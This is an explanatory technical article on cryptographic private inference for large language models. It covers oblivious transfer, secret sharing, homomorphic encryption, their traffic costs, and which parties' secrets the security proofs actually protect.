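# Using oblivious transfer to hide AI model weights and user queries from the hosting provider

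## What is to be hidden, and from whom

Private inference means running a machine-learning model on a query so that the query, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or both stay hidden from the other parties. One method uses oblivious transfer, a cryptographic exchange dating from 1981 in which one party receives one of several messages from another without revealing which one. By repeating the exchange many times, two parties who do not trust each other can carry out a computation together. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that this works for any function a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether it is practical for a language model with hundreds of billions of weights.

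### An ordinary request

When someone asks a hosted chatbot about a lump on their neck, encryption protects the question as it crosses the network, and the server may also store it encrypted on disk. Neither protects the question during computation, because the server decrypts the text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through the model's layers. During this process, the machine's memory holds the prompt, the weights, the intermediate values passed between layers, and the answer, all in readable form. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the chipmaker's guide to protected machines, lists much the same items, plus metadata about the request and a cache discussed below.

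Multiplying weights by inputs requires direct access to the values of both, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), so whoever controls the machine can see them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a hosted service built to prevent this, says that in a conventional set-up the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. The intermediate values need as much protection as the prompt, even though they look like noise. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) mentions attacks that rebuild a user's input from them.

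### Owner, host and client

The model owner trained the model and holds its weights, the host runs the machines, and the client sends the query and wants the answer.

Often the owner is its own host. A developer who calls Anthropic's models through Anthropic's own platform sends the prompt straight to the company that trained them, and the company's rules decide what happens next. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. By default no employee can read them, though a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a log records each access. Here the client has a query to hide from one company. The weights never leave that company's control, so the owner worries mainly about clients, and in particular about model extraction: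 recovering the weights, or a working copy of the model, by querying it. (An owner may still rent bare machines from a cloud company, in which case there is a second host underneath the first.)

In the other common case, a cloud company runs the model on the owner's behalf, as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each outside model provider's models run in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. The owner's weights are then on the cloud company's hardware, and the client's prompt goes to a company that did not train the model.

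Who reads the prompt in that case depends on the terms of service, which can change. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By November, AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, that its staff may review them, and that it passes nothing to Anthropic.

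AWS also makes the stronger claim that a newer inference engine, Mantle, gives its operators no technical means of reaching customer data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders have trouble checking controls of this sort, but add that a third party did verify the restrictions in AWS's Nitro System, a related design. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also makes an exception to the no-access rule so that AWS can detect abuse.

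Some services rely on special hardware instead of promises. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor region whose memory the chip encrypts and whose software a client can check remotely, so that the machine's operator cannot read what is inside. The data are still unencrypted within that region. Cryptographic private inference aims to keep the machine that does the computation from ever holding the secret in readable form. However, a two-party protocol does not directly fit a cloud-hosted model, which involves an owner, a host and a client. Security proofs are needed to establish which of them a given arrangement protects.

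### The cryptographic tools

In oblivious transfer (OT), a sender holds several messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. OT alone is enough for private inference when a model has only two possible inputs. Suppose an insurer's entire model is a table that gives non-smokers a risk score of 2 and smokers a score of 7. The insurer offers both scores by OT, and the client picks the one that applies. A smoker gets the 7 without learning the other score, and the insurer does not learn whether the client smokes.

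Oblivious transfer (OT) alone is impractical for a whole language model, because a table covering every ten-token prompt from a 50,000-token vocabulary would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. Protocols instead use OT for very small steps and need enormous numbers of them. Building each transfer from scratch requires slow public-key cryptography. OT extension avoids most of that work by producing millions of transfers from a few slow ones plus fast symmetric cryptography.

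Between steps, the parties must store intermediate values that neither may see. They can do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. In the additive version, the parts sum to the secret. For example, working with remainders after division by 100, one party might hold 85 and the other 27. They sum to 112, which leaves a remainder of 12, but each number is random on its own. If the parties also share 30 as 44 and 86, each can add its own two parts without communicating. They get 29 and 13, which sum to 42, the total of 12 and 30.

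Multiplying the two secrets is harder than adding them. Their product includes terms such as 85 × 86, in which each party holds one factor and may not reveal it to the other. Addition produces no such terms, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, describe additions on shares as free, while each multiplication needs either OT or a supply of specially prepared random numbers, along with a lot of data transmission.

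Two-party computation (2PC) protocols let two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. The usual example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. They could both tell a trusted friend, who would announce the answer. Weinreich, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld (2022), in *Encrypted machine learning of molecular quantum properties*, present 2PC as a way to replace the friend, with the millionaires exchanging encrypted messages to get the same answer.

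A protocol that reveals only the agreed output can still expose private inputs, because the output may be enough to infer them. If two colleagues privately compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own to find the other's. No protocol can prevent this, since they agreed to reveal the sum. Similarly, a client can learn about a hidden model from its answers to thousands of queries, so model extraction remains possible even when the cryptography works perfectly.

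Garbled circuits are one way to carry out a 2PC. One party writes the function as an encrypted logic circuit and the other evaluates it. The smallest useful circuit has a single gate. Suppose two firms want to learn only whether both favour a merger. Firm A generates four random keys, one for each possible answer by each firm. It encrypts each of the four possible outcomes under the matching pair of keys, shuffles them, and sends them to Firm B together with the key for its own answer. B gets the key for its answer through an oblivious transfer, which keeps A from learning which key B took. With these two keys, B can decrypt only one outcome.

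Homomorphic encryption (HE) instead allows arithmetic on encrypted data. For example, a client encrypts 3 and 4 and sends the ciphertexts to a host. The host adds them without knowing what they contain, and the client decrypts the sum to get 7. The client and host exchange no messages during the calculation, which suits slow networks. But HE requires heavy computation, because ciphertexts are far larger than the numbers inside them and need a slow refresh, called bootstrapping, after a limited number of successive multiplications. Many systems for neural networks are hybrid protocols that use HE for the matrix products and OT for the other steps.

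All these guarantees depend on how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it sees, like a host that runs the right software and keeps a copy of every message. A malicious party may depart from the protocol, for instance by sending a malformed message and watching how the other side reacts. Das and colleagues found that most private-inference systems for language models assume semi-honest parties, because guarding against malicious ones adds substantial overhead.

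Another way to make the protocol more efficient is to add a non-colluding helper, a party trusted not to share what it sees with the others. An auction of Danish sugar-beet production contracts used a similar arrangement. The farmers did not want Danisco, the country's only beet processor, to see their bids, so Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers ran the auction as a three-way computation, probably the first commercial use of the technique. Adding a helper weakens the privacy guarantee, because any two of the three parties could pool what they hold. The farmers accepted that risk, but a client and a cloud company may find it harder to agree on whom to trust.

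### What a transformer does

Current language models are transformers, stacks of dozens of nearly identical layers. Each layer does two main things to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens.

Attention lets each token use information from the others. The layer multiplies its input by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token (this query is unrelated to the client's query). It compares each query with the keys to get scores, which determine how much of each value to mix in. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

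The feed-forward part then multiplies its input by a large weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second large matrix. The function is often GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, pushes large negative ones to nearly zero, and changes smoothly in between. For example, 3 stays close to 3, 1 becomes 0.84, and −3 becomes −0.004. ReLU, an older and cruder alternative, replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers also rescale their values to a standard spread using LayerNorm, which involves dividing by a square root.

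For private inference, it is useful to distinguish linear layers, which multiply by weight matrices, from non-linear layers, which apply functions such as ReLU, GELU and softmax. On ordinary hardware, the matrix products take most of the computation. In cryptographic protocols, the non-linear layers are harder, because secret shares and ciphertexts handle the additions and multiplications that make up a matrix product more easily than exponentials, divisions or comparisons. According to Das and colleagues, multiplying secret shares by a weight matrix takes one round of messages, while softmax and GELU take many. Under homomorphic encryption (HE), GELU adds relatively little overhead, and the square root in LayerNorm adds the most. Li and colleagues cite one early system that spent more than 85% of its running time on the non-linear layers.

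This is why so much of the research involves replacing awkward functions with easier ones. One published substitute for GELU, which Li and colleagues reproduce, is the quadratic 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. At x = −3 it gives 0.875, while GELU is almost zero. The substitution changes the model slightly, so it needs further training to recover its accuracy. A fast result may therefore be due partly to the protocol and partly to the altered network.

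Some transformers, such as the older BERT family, read a text once and return a classification. Models that generate text, such as chatbots, produce one token per pass through all the layers and append it to the text before the next pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A private protocol has to repeat its cryptographic work for each new token, and it also has to keep the cache hidden because the cache is derived from the client's text.

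### From a small model to a large one

The goal is reachable for a small model. Weinreich and colleagues used OT to run kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts by comparing a query with stored examples, without either side seeing the other's data. This took about a million times as long as normal. At that rate, a one-millisecond prediction would take about seventeen minutes, which a chemist might accept to protect a valuable molecule. But the largest language models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, while the largest that Das and colleagues found running under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion. Can the same family of techniques work for the largest models, and if not, is the obstacle overhead or leakage?

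Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and they support different conclusions. A security proof covers models of every size, but only under stated assumptions about who cheats and who colludes, and it contains no running times. Experiments provide running times, but only for a particular model, set of machines and network. For models too large to test, audits check whether published results are comparable and estimate the resources needed, assuming that resource use keeps growing as it did on smaller models. A successful attack shows that something leaks under the conditions the attacker had, but the absence of a known attack shows little. Deployed services show what companies will pay for and what they insist on being able to read. Those choices may have as much to do with policing misuse as with the price of cryptography.

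## Theory: how oblivious transfer computes a model

### Half a message

Oblivious transfer comes from a problem in Rabin's 1981 paper, *How to Exchange Secrets with Oblivious Transfer*. Alice and Bob each hold the password to a file that the other wants to read. Neither wants to send first, because the other could then open the file and stop replying. Rabin's solution used a message that reaches Bob half the time, without Alice finding out whether it arrived.

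The trick relies on factoring. Alice multiplies two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and sends Bob the product, 77. (Real primes would have hundreds of digits, so Bob could not factor the product himself.) Bob picks a number, say 10, squares it, and sends back the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. Alice can compute them because she knows the primes, and she returns one of them, but she cannot tell which one Bob started from. If she returns 10 or 67, Bob learns nothing useful. If she returns 45, Bob subtracts his 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so gives him both primes. The number 32 gives him the factor 11 in the same way. Alice can then encrypt a message so that only someone with the primes can read it, and Bob can read it with probability one half.

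In Rabin's full protocol, Alice notices when Bob opens his file, which lets her work out his password. The exchange fails one time in four, and then neither gets anything. Rabin ended by asking what other applications the transfer might have.

*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) defines 1-out-of-2 oblivious transfer, in which the sender has two messages and the receiver gets exactly one, decided by chance. The paper uses it to let two parties sign a contract over a network without either getting a usable signature much before the other. Later versions let the receiver choose the message, and cryptographers have shown that the variants are equivalent.

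Even and colleagues also showed how to build the transfer from any public-key cryptosystem, not only from factoring. In a typical construction, the sender publishes an encryption key and two random numbers. The receiver encrypts a secret number, adds one of the two random numbers, and sends the sum. The sender subtracts each random number in turn and decrypts both results. One decryption gives the receiver's secret number and the other gives a meaningless number, but the sender cannot tell which is which. The sender therefore masks the first message with the first result and the second message with the second, and sends both to the receiver, who can unmask only one.

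### From one transfer to any computation

Any computation with inputs of a fixed size can be written as a circuit of XOR and AND gates on single bits. (XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1.) In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a very general answer to Rabin's question by showing how parties who do not trust each other can evaluate such a circuit together. In the now-standard two-party version, the parties split every bit into two shares, one for each party, whose XOR is the true bit. They can then evaluate an XOR gate without communicating, because each party can XOR its own shares.

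The parties use an oblivious transfer to compute an AND gate. Suppose a model owner and a client hold shares of two secret bits. The owner's shares are 1 and 0 and the client's are 0 and 1, so both secret bits are 1. The owner doesn't know the client's shares, so it computes the answer for all four possibilities and hides each answer by XORing it with the same random bit, here 1. For client shares 00, 01, 10 and 11, the hidden answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The client's shares are 01, so it uses a 1-out-of-4 transfer to receive the second hidden answer, 0, as its new share. The owner keeps the random bit, 1, as its own. The new shares XOR to 1, which is the correct output, and neither party has learned it.

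Repeating this gate by gate evaluates the whole circuit. Goldreich and Vainish (1988) showed that general secure computation reduces to the 1-out-of-2 transfer. In the same year, Joe Kilian proved that OT is enough for any two-party function even when one party cheats, which is why cryptographers call it complete. OT is also necessary, because any method that handles every two-party function must handle picking one message out of two, which is itself such a function.

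These theorems cover neural networks. Both parties know the network's architecture, which fixes the circuit. The owner's private input is the weights, and the client's is the query. The proofs hold for circuits of any size, so OT can hide even a trillion-weight model's weights from the client and the query from the owner. The proofs give little indication of whether this would be practical.

According to Chang and Lu's 2001 paper, *Oblivious Polynomial Evaluation and Oblivious Neural Learning*, the overhead of the general protocols is proportional to the size of the circuit, which is the best one can expect in theory. But Chang and Lu considered these protocols "far from being practical". In *Oblivious Evaluation of Multivariate Polynomials*, Tassa, Jarrous and Ben-Ya'akov give the same reason for looking beyond the general protocols.

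Computing a model gate by gate requires too many gates. Schoolbook multiplication of two 64-bit numbers, keeping the last 64 bits of the product, takes about 4,000 AND gates. Applying a 768-by-768 weight matrix to 128 tokens takes about 75 million multiplications, so this single step of a small transformer would need about 300 billion AND gates. Researchers therefore looked for ways to multiply whole numbers without breaking each multiplication into gates.

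### Polynomials and an early private network

Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas studied a narrower problem, in which the owner has a polynomial P, the client has a number x, and the client should learn only P(x). In their protocol, the client hides points that depend on x among random decoys. The owner evaluates a masked polynomial at every point, and the client uses OT to collect only the results for the genuine points, from which it reconstructs P(x). This takes much less work than evaluating a circuit. However, the client's privacy also depends on the owner being unable to pick out the genuine points. Naor and Pinkas had to introduce this assumption themselves, and other cryptographers soon found that picking out the points might be easier than expected.

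Chang and Lu's protocol uses only OT. The owner writes each coefficient of the polynomial in binary. For each bit, the client prepares a random mask and the same mask plus the amount that bit would contribute to the answer if it were 1. The owner takes the first value if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1, then adds up the values it took and returns the total. The client subtracts the masks to get P(x). A polynomial of degree 3 over 32-bit numbers needs 3 × 32 = 96 transfers. OT works equally well in either direction, and in this protocol the client is the sender and the owner is the receiver.

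Chang and Lu then applied the method to neural networks. In what they called oblivious neural computing, now called private inference, Alice uses her secret network to classify inputs that other people keep secret from her. In oblivious neural learning, Bob uses his own examples to improve Alice's network without showing them to her or learning anything about the network. They also described a variant in which both parties start with random shares of the inputs and end with random shares of the output. A network with many layers needs this variant because the values passed between layers must also stay hidden.

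### Multiplying with transfers

In this example, all numbers are remainders after division by 16, so each fits in four bits. The sender holds a = 5 and the receiver holds b = 3, which is 0011 in binary. They want shares of the product, 15. The sender picks four random masks, 7, 2, 9 and 4, one for each bit of b starting from the lowest. For bit i, counting from 0, the sender offers two values, the mask alone and the mask plus a × 2ⁱ. The receiver takes the first if its bit is 0 and the second if its bit is 1.

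| Bit i of b | Its value | Mask | Mask + 5 × 2ⁱ (mod 16) | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The receiver adds up the numbers it received to get 37, which is 5 modulo 16. The sender adds up the masks to get 22 and takes the negative, which is 10 modulo 16. The two shares, 5 and 10, add up to 15. The sender has seen no part of b, and the receiver has seen only numbers hidden by random masks.

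A 64-bit multiplication takes 64 transfers in this scheme, compared with about 4,000 AND gates. The messages also get shorter with each transfer. For bit 3, the sender's two options differ by 5 × 8, and a multiple of 8 modulo 16 can only be 0 or 8, so one bit can carry the difference. The four transfers need messages of 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, an average of 2.5. For ℓ-bit numbers, the average is (ℓ + 1)/2.

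In a real network, neither party knows b, because b comes from the previous layer and each party holds only a share of it. The owner multiplies a by its own share of b alone, and the two parties use oblivious transfers only to multiply a by the client's share.

### Making transfers cheap

Even 64 transfers per multiplication would be impractical without OT extension, which uses slow public-key cryptography only for a few initial transfers. The standard protocol, IKNP, starts with about 128 ordinary transfers. It is named after Yuval Ishai, Kilian, Kobbi Nissim and Erez Petrank, who published it in 2003.

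The sender begins by choosing one secret string s of 128 bits. For each of the millions of transfers to come, the receiver has a fresh random string t. The aim is for the sender to end up with t itself when the receiver's choice is 0 and with t XOR s when it is 1, without knowing which of the two it has. To arrange this, the parties run one ordinary transfer for each bit of s, with their roles reversed. The receiver lines up its strings as the rows of a table and offers the table column by column, each column either as it stands or XORed with its whole list of choices. The sender takes one version or the other according to the matching bit of s. (The parties can keep these 128 transfers short by sending small keys, from which they generate the long columns.)

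The sender now makes two encryption keys for each transfer, one by hashing the string it holds and the other by hashing that string XOR s. It encrypts the first message with the first key and the second message with the second. For example, with three-bit strings, suppose s is 101, t is 011 and the receiver's choice is 1, so the sender holds 110. The sender hashes 110 to make the first key and 110 XOR 101, which is 011, to make the second. The receiver knows 011 and can open the second message, but would have to guess s to open the first.

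Hashing is fast, so most of the remaining overhead is network traffic. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020), a system for private inference on image networks, puts the traffic for each transfer at 128 bits plus the two messages. When the two messages differ by a fixed amount, as they do in the multiplication above, the protocol can generate the random mask, and the sender needs to send only one message's worth of data. This is called a correlated OT, and it takes 128 + ℓ bits for ℓ-bit messages.

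Silent OT, a more recent kind of extension, removes most of the 128 bits as well. The best-known example is Ferret, from 2020. The parties exchange a small amount of data to set up related strings that differ in only a few places. Each party then uses a public matrix to stretch its strings, on its own machine, into a long supply of correlated transfers. The results look random as long as it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations in which a few of the answers are wrong. These transfers start with random choices and random messages. To use one, the receiver sends one bit indicating whether its random choice matches the one it wants, and the sender adjusts the real messages accordingly.

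Lu, Huang and colleagues chose Ferret over IKNP for *BumbleBee*, their private-inference system for transformers, because it sends less data, although it needs more local computation. Spreading that computation over many processor cores took a good deal of engineering. Ferret reduces only the overhead, and the messages themselves still have to cross the network, so silent OT helps most with steps that use huge numbers of very short transfers.

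### Comparing numbers, and ReLU

Comparison is one such step. Suppose the owner holds x and the client holds y, and they want shares of a bit indicating whether x is less than y. Rathee and colleagues split both numbers into blocks. If each number has a high block and a low block, x is smaller when its high block is smaller, or when the high blocks are equal and its low block is smaller.

For each block, the owner prepares a table with one row for every value the client's block could have. Suppose the owner holds x = 6 and the client holds y = 7, which are 01|10 and 01|11 in binary, split into two-bit blocks. The owner's low block is 2, so its table lists whether 2 is less than 0, 1, 2 and 3, giving the entries 0, 0, 0 and 1. The owner XORs every entry with the same random bit, say 1, to get 1, 1, 1 and 0. The client's low block is 3, so it receives the last entry, 0. The client's 0 and the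 owner's random 1 are shares of the result, since they XOR to 1, which means that 2 is less than 3. The same transfer gives the client a share of whether the blocks are equal. The parties then use AND gates to combine the results for neighbouring blocks in pairs until one answer remains.

Larger blocks need fewer AND gates but longer tables (128 rows for a seven-bit block). For 32-bit numbers, Rathee and colleagues calculated that seven-bit blocks minimise traffic, at 2,930 bits per comparison. In practice they used four-bit blocks, which increase traffic by about 30% but need only a third of the computation, and ran faster on both networks they tried.

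ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows from this in two steps. The parties first find the sign of a number that neither of them knows. Computers usually store signed numbers so that the top bit is 1 for negatives. With four bits, −3 is stored as 13, which the parties might hold as shares 6 and 7. Both shares have a top bit of 0, but their lower three bits add up to 13 and carry a 1 into the top position, which makes the number negative. The top bit of the secret is therefore the XOR of the shares' top bits and the carry. The carry is 1 if 6 + 7 is greater than 7, the largest three-bit number, or equivalently if 7 − 6 is less than 7. The party holding 6 can compute 7 − 6 alone and the other already holds 7, so they can find the carry with an ordinary comparison.

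In the second step, the parties use two more transfers to get fresh shares of either the number or zero, depending on the shared sign bit, without either party learning which. For 32-bit numbers, the whole ReLU takes 3,298 bits of traffic, compared with 32,256 for garbled circuits, which most earlier systems used instead. The OT protocol takes seven rounds of messages and a garbled circuit takes two. The extra rounds would matter for a single ReLU on a slow connection, but a network layer can have a million ReLUs, and the parties run them all in the same seven rounds.

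Most of that traffic is overhead. With four-bit blocks, Rathee and colleagues give an upper bound of 128ℓ + 18ℓ bits for an ℓ-bit ReLU, and the 128ℓ term comes from the 128 bits that accompany the transfers. Silent OT can therefore reduce ReLU's traffic considerably.

### Rounding, GELU and softmax

Fractions add communication to these protocols, which work on whole numbers and store a fraction by multiplying it by a fixed power of two. With a factor of 4, the parties write 1.5 as 6 and 2.5 as 10. The product, 60, stands for 3.75 with a factor of 16, so the parties must divide it by 4 to get back to the original scale. If each party divides its own share, the result is often off by one in the last place and, with a small probability, completely wrong. Rathee and colleagues worked out the exact correction, which requires comparisons. One such division takes 4,310 bits of communication for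 32-bit numbers when the factor is 2¹², which is more than a ReLU takes. The parties must do it for every number that comes out of a matrix product, so even linear layers require comparisons.

Transformers need smoother functions than ReLU, and protocol designers build them from the same parts. Lu and colleagues replace GELU with four pieces: nearly zero below −5, a cubic polynomial from −5 to −1.97, a degree-6 polynomial from −1.97 to 3, and the input itself above 3. The parties evaluate both polynomials on every input, compare the input with the three boundaries, and use the shared results to select the right piece. All three comparisons involve the same secret number, so they can use one set of transfers, which cut the computing time for GELU by about 35%.

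For softmax, the parties first find the largest score by repeated comparison and subtract it from every score, so that every exponent is zero or negative. They then approximate eˣ by dividing x by 64, adding 1, and squaring the result six times. For x = −1, this gives 0.365, compared with the true value of 0.368. If x is below about −14, they set eˣ to zero. Finally, they divide each exponential by the sum of all of them.

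Unlike the quadratic substitute for GELU described earlier, these approximations are close enough to use with existing models without retraining. Lu and colleagues report that the GELU approximation lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Computing 2²⁰ GELUs, about a million, took 0.40 GB of traffic, against 16.06 GB with an earlier OT-based method. (Here and below, 1 GB is 2³⁰ bytes.) A single pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, needs about 3.9 million GELUs.

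### The price of a matrix product

Suppose the owner has a weight matrix with M rows and N columns, and the parties hold shares of an input with N rows and K columns, one column per token. Rathee and colleagues' protocol computes the matrix product with N·K·ℓ correlated transfers, each with a message of M(ℓ + 1)/2 bits.

Both parts of the formula come from the multiplication modulo 16. The input contains N·K numbers of ℓ bits each, and each bit is the client's choice in one transfer. Each input number multiplies all M weights in a column of the matrix. Because the client's choice is the same for all M products, the owner can pack them into one long message instead of running M separate transfers. The factor (ℓ + 1)/2 is the average length found above.

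Now take the 768 by 768 weight matrix and 128 tokens, with 64-bit numbers:

- the number of transfers is 768 × 128 × 64, or about 6.3 million;
- each message has 768 × 65/2 = 24,960 bits;
- the messages come to 18.3 GB in total, or 18.4 GB with 128 bits of overhead for each transfer.

Lu and colleagues ran this product with the OT method, using IKNP, and measured 18.41 GB. They also measured the step that looks up one word in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, which a private protocol treats as a matrix product to hide the word. The formula gives 9.39 GB for this step and they measured 9.41 GB, so the formula is reliable.

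The weight matrix takes up only 4.5 MB at 64 bits per weight, so the parties send about 4,000 times as much data as it contains. Each multiplication requires sending 260 bytes, so every billion weights would add about 242 GB of traffic per token. Silent OT hardly helps, because it removes only 128 of the roughly 25,000 bits in each transfer.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) needs far less traffic. With the HE method that Lu and colleagues designed, the same 768 by 768 product took 5.02 MB, less than a three-thousandth of the OT figure. The client encrypts its share of the input and sends it to the owner. The owner multiplies the ciphertexts by the weights, adds a random mask that becomes its share of the result, and sends the masked result back for the client to decrypt. All 75 million multiplications happen on the owner's machine, and only the encrypted input and output cross the network. As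 Rathee and colleagues point out, the traffic therefore depends on their sizes and not on the number of multiplications. In this example the unencrypted input and output would total 1.5 MB, so encryption and packing roughly triple the traffic.

HE schemes encrypt polynomials, and the product of two polynomials contains the sums that a matrix product needs along with others that it doesn't, so most of a returned ciphertext tends to be unneeded. For example, to multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4), one can write them as 1 + 2X and 4 + 3X, whose product is 4 + 11X + 6X². Only the middle coefficient is needed, since 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Previous protocols of this kind sent the unneeded coefficients too, and required 30.16 MB for the earlier example. Lu and colleagues reduce this to 5.02 MB by removing those coefficients while the polynomials are still encrypted and fitting several results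 into one ciphertext. An existing packing technique reached the same size but took 7.07 seconds, against 0.51 seconds for theirs.

The OT method took 160 seconds on the same machines, over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending 18.41 GB at that speed takes 158 seconds, so the processors spent nearly all that time waiting for the network. A faster link would narrow the gap. In 2020, using slower HE code and a connection about three times as fast, Rathee and colleagues found that OT was faster than HE on two of their three image networks when both machines were in the same region. HE was faster on all three when the machines were on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

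Lu and colleagues use HE for all their multiplications. Comparisons are still awkward under HE, so they keep OT for comparing and selecting, where the messages are short and Ferret saves the most.

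## Theory: what the security proofs promise, and to whom

Private-inference protocols usually come with a security proof. The proof's value to a client or model owner depends on the definition of security used and on who is treated as the possible spy.

### Comparing with an ideal world

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an imagined ideal world. In the ideal world, both parties send their inputs to a completely trusted outsider, like the friend who compares the two millionaires' fortunes, and get back only the answer. The real protocol is secure if no party can learn more from it than they would in the ideal world. Another approach would be to list everything that must not happen, such as the owner learning the query or the client learning any weight, but Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) object in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*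 that nobody could tell when such a list was complete.

Security proofs usually work by simulation. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, defines a party's view as its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. The protocol is secure if a program, called the simulator, can use only the party's own input and output to produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from a real one. The party could have run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing from the real messages beyond what it could compute from its own input and output.

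In the earlier example of multiplication modulo 16, the sender held 5 and the receiver held 3. The receiver got the messages 12, 12, 9 and 4, which add up to 5 modulo 16, its share of the product. A simulator that has never seen the sender's number can pick three messages at random, say 3, 8 and 14, and then choose 12 as the fourth so that the total is again 5 modulo 16. The sender masks every real message with a fresh random number, so the real messages are also random apart from their total. Any given list is therefore as likely to come from the real protocol as from the simulator, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's number.

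This simulation is perfect, but it assumes a perfect oblivious transfer. Most simulations are indistinguishable from a real run of the protocol only to tests that finish in a reasonable time. According to Evans and colleagues, designers typically choose keys that would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. For attacks that get a single try during the protocol, they often accept a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success, or about one in a trillion.

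A transformer needs millions of such steps, and nobody writes one simulator for all of them. Rathee and colleagues prove the larger protocol secure assuming that a trusted party carries out each smaller one, such as a comparison. They separately prove that the real comparison is as secure as one carried out by the trusted party. The smaller protocols can be combined because each ends with fresh shares, which look random to the party that holds them.

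### What stays visible

The outsider in the ideal world computes one particular function, and the designers decide how much of its description is public. Rathee and colleagues treat the network as publicly known and only its weights as secret. Das and colleagues found that "model privacy" usually means this, with the architecture, matrix sizes and input length all visible. Both parties also know the number formats, since they have to agree on how many bits each number takes.

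Much of this would be hard to hide anyway, because it determines the traffic. In the OT matrix product described earlier, an input with 768 numbers per token and 64 bits per number needs 768 × 64 = 49,152 transfers for each token, so the owner can count a query's tokens without being able to read it. The client could pad every query to a fixed length, but the protocol would then have to process the padding too. When a model generates text, the number of passes also reveals the answer's length. Das and colleagues report that some papers include leaks of this kind in their security model, some explicitly exclude them, and others leave them out without comment.

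The guarantee also doesn't cover what the output reveals about the weights, because the client receives the output in the ideal world too. How much it reveals depends on whether the service returns, for example, one chosen token or a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A simulation proof can be valid for either design.

In a semi-honest proof, the simulator only has to imitate the view of a party that follows the protocol. Lindell calls this a very weak model of an attacker, and warns that a party may be able to break such a protocol completely by making its "random" choices in a non-random way. In the merger example, firm A is supposed to encrypt a table that reveals only whether both firms favour the merger. If A instead fills in the table so that the outcome is always B's own answer, B cannot detect this because it sees only encrypted entries. When B announces the outcome, A learns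 B's answer.

Semi-honest security still has uses. Lindell suggests it for parties who basically trust each other but want no record of their input to exist elsewhere. Evans and colleagues suggest it for parties who will behave honestly but cannot rule out a later break-in to their storage. A hospital that uses a reputable model provider might be in either position. Semi-honest security suits a model owner less well when anyone can sign up as a client, because researchers have shown that clients who deviate from such a protocol can extract the weights.

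Proofs against malicious parties only partly close this gap. Lindell points out that a malicious party may replace its real input with another. It could do the same in the ideal world, so an owner could run a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertises without violating the definition. Preventing this requires an additional proof that the weights are the promised ones. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, only 4 assume malicious parties, 55 assume semi-honest ones, and 3 are unclear.

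### Who has to be trusted

Most private-inference systems use one of four arrangements, or a combination of them.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who could expose secrets by colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and client run 2PC | The owner and whoever runs its machines | No one, as there are only two parties |
| Two or three servers hold shares of the weights and the query | The owner, but no single server | Usually any two of the servers |
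| A dealer supplies random numbers for a 2PC | Same as without the dealer | The dealer and either party |
| One server computes on HE ciphertexts | The server, unless the weights are encrypted too | If the weights are encrypted, the server and whoever holds the key |

Standard 2PC, the arrangement in Rathee and colleagues' work, hides the query from the owner and the weights from the client, but it does not hide the weights from a cloud company that runs the owner's side. By definition, a party's view includes its own input, and the owner's input is the weights in readable form. A cloud company that runs the owner's machines has the owner's entire view, so it can copy the model, though it cannot read the query. To prevent copying, the owner has to split the weights among several servers, encrypt them, or put them in a TEE, which requires trusting the chipmaker.

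Das and colleagues, like most of the field, define model privacy as hiding the model from the client, so a paper that claims to protect both the query and the model is easy to misread as hiding the model from the hosting provider. In their audit, 49 of the 62 systems protect both, and 43 are either two-party or client-server systems, so at least 30 must be in both groups. A model owner who runs one of these 30 on rented cloud machines would normally get no protection from the cloud company.

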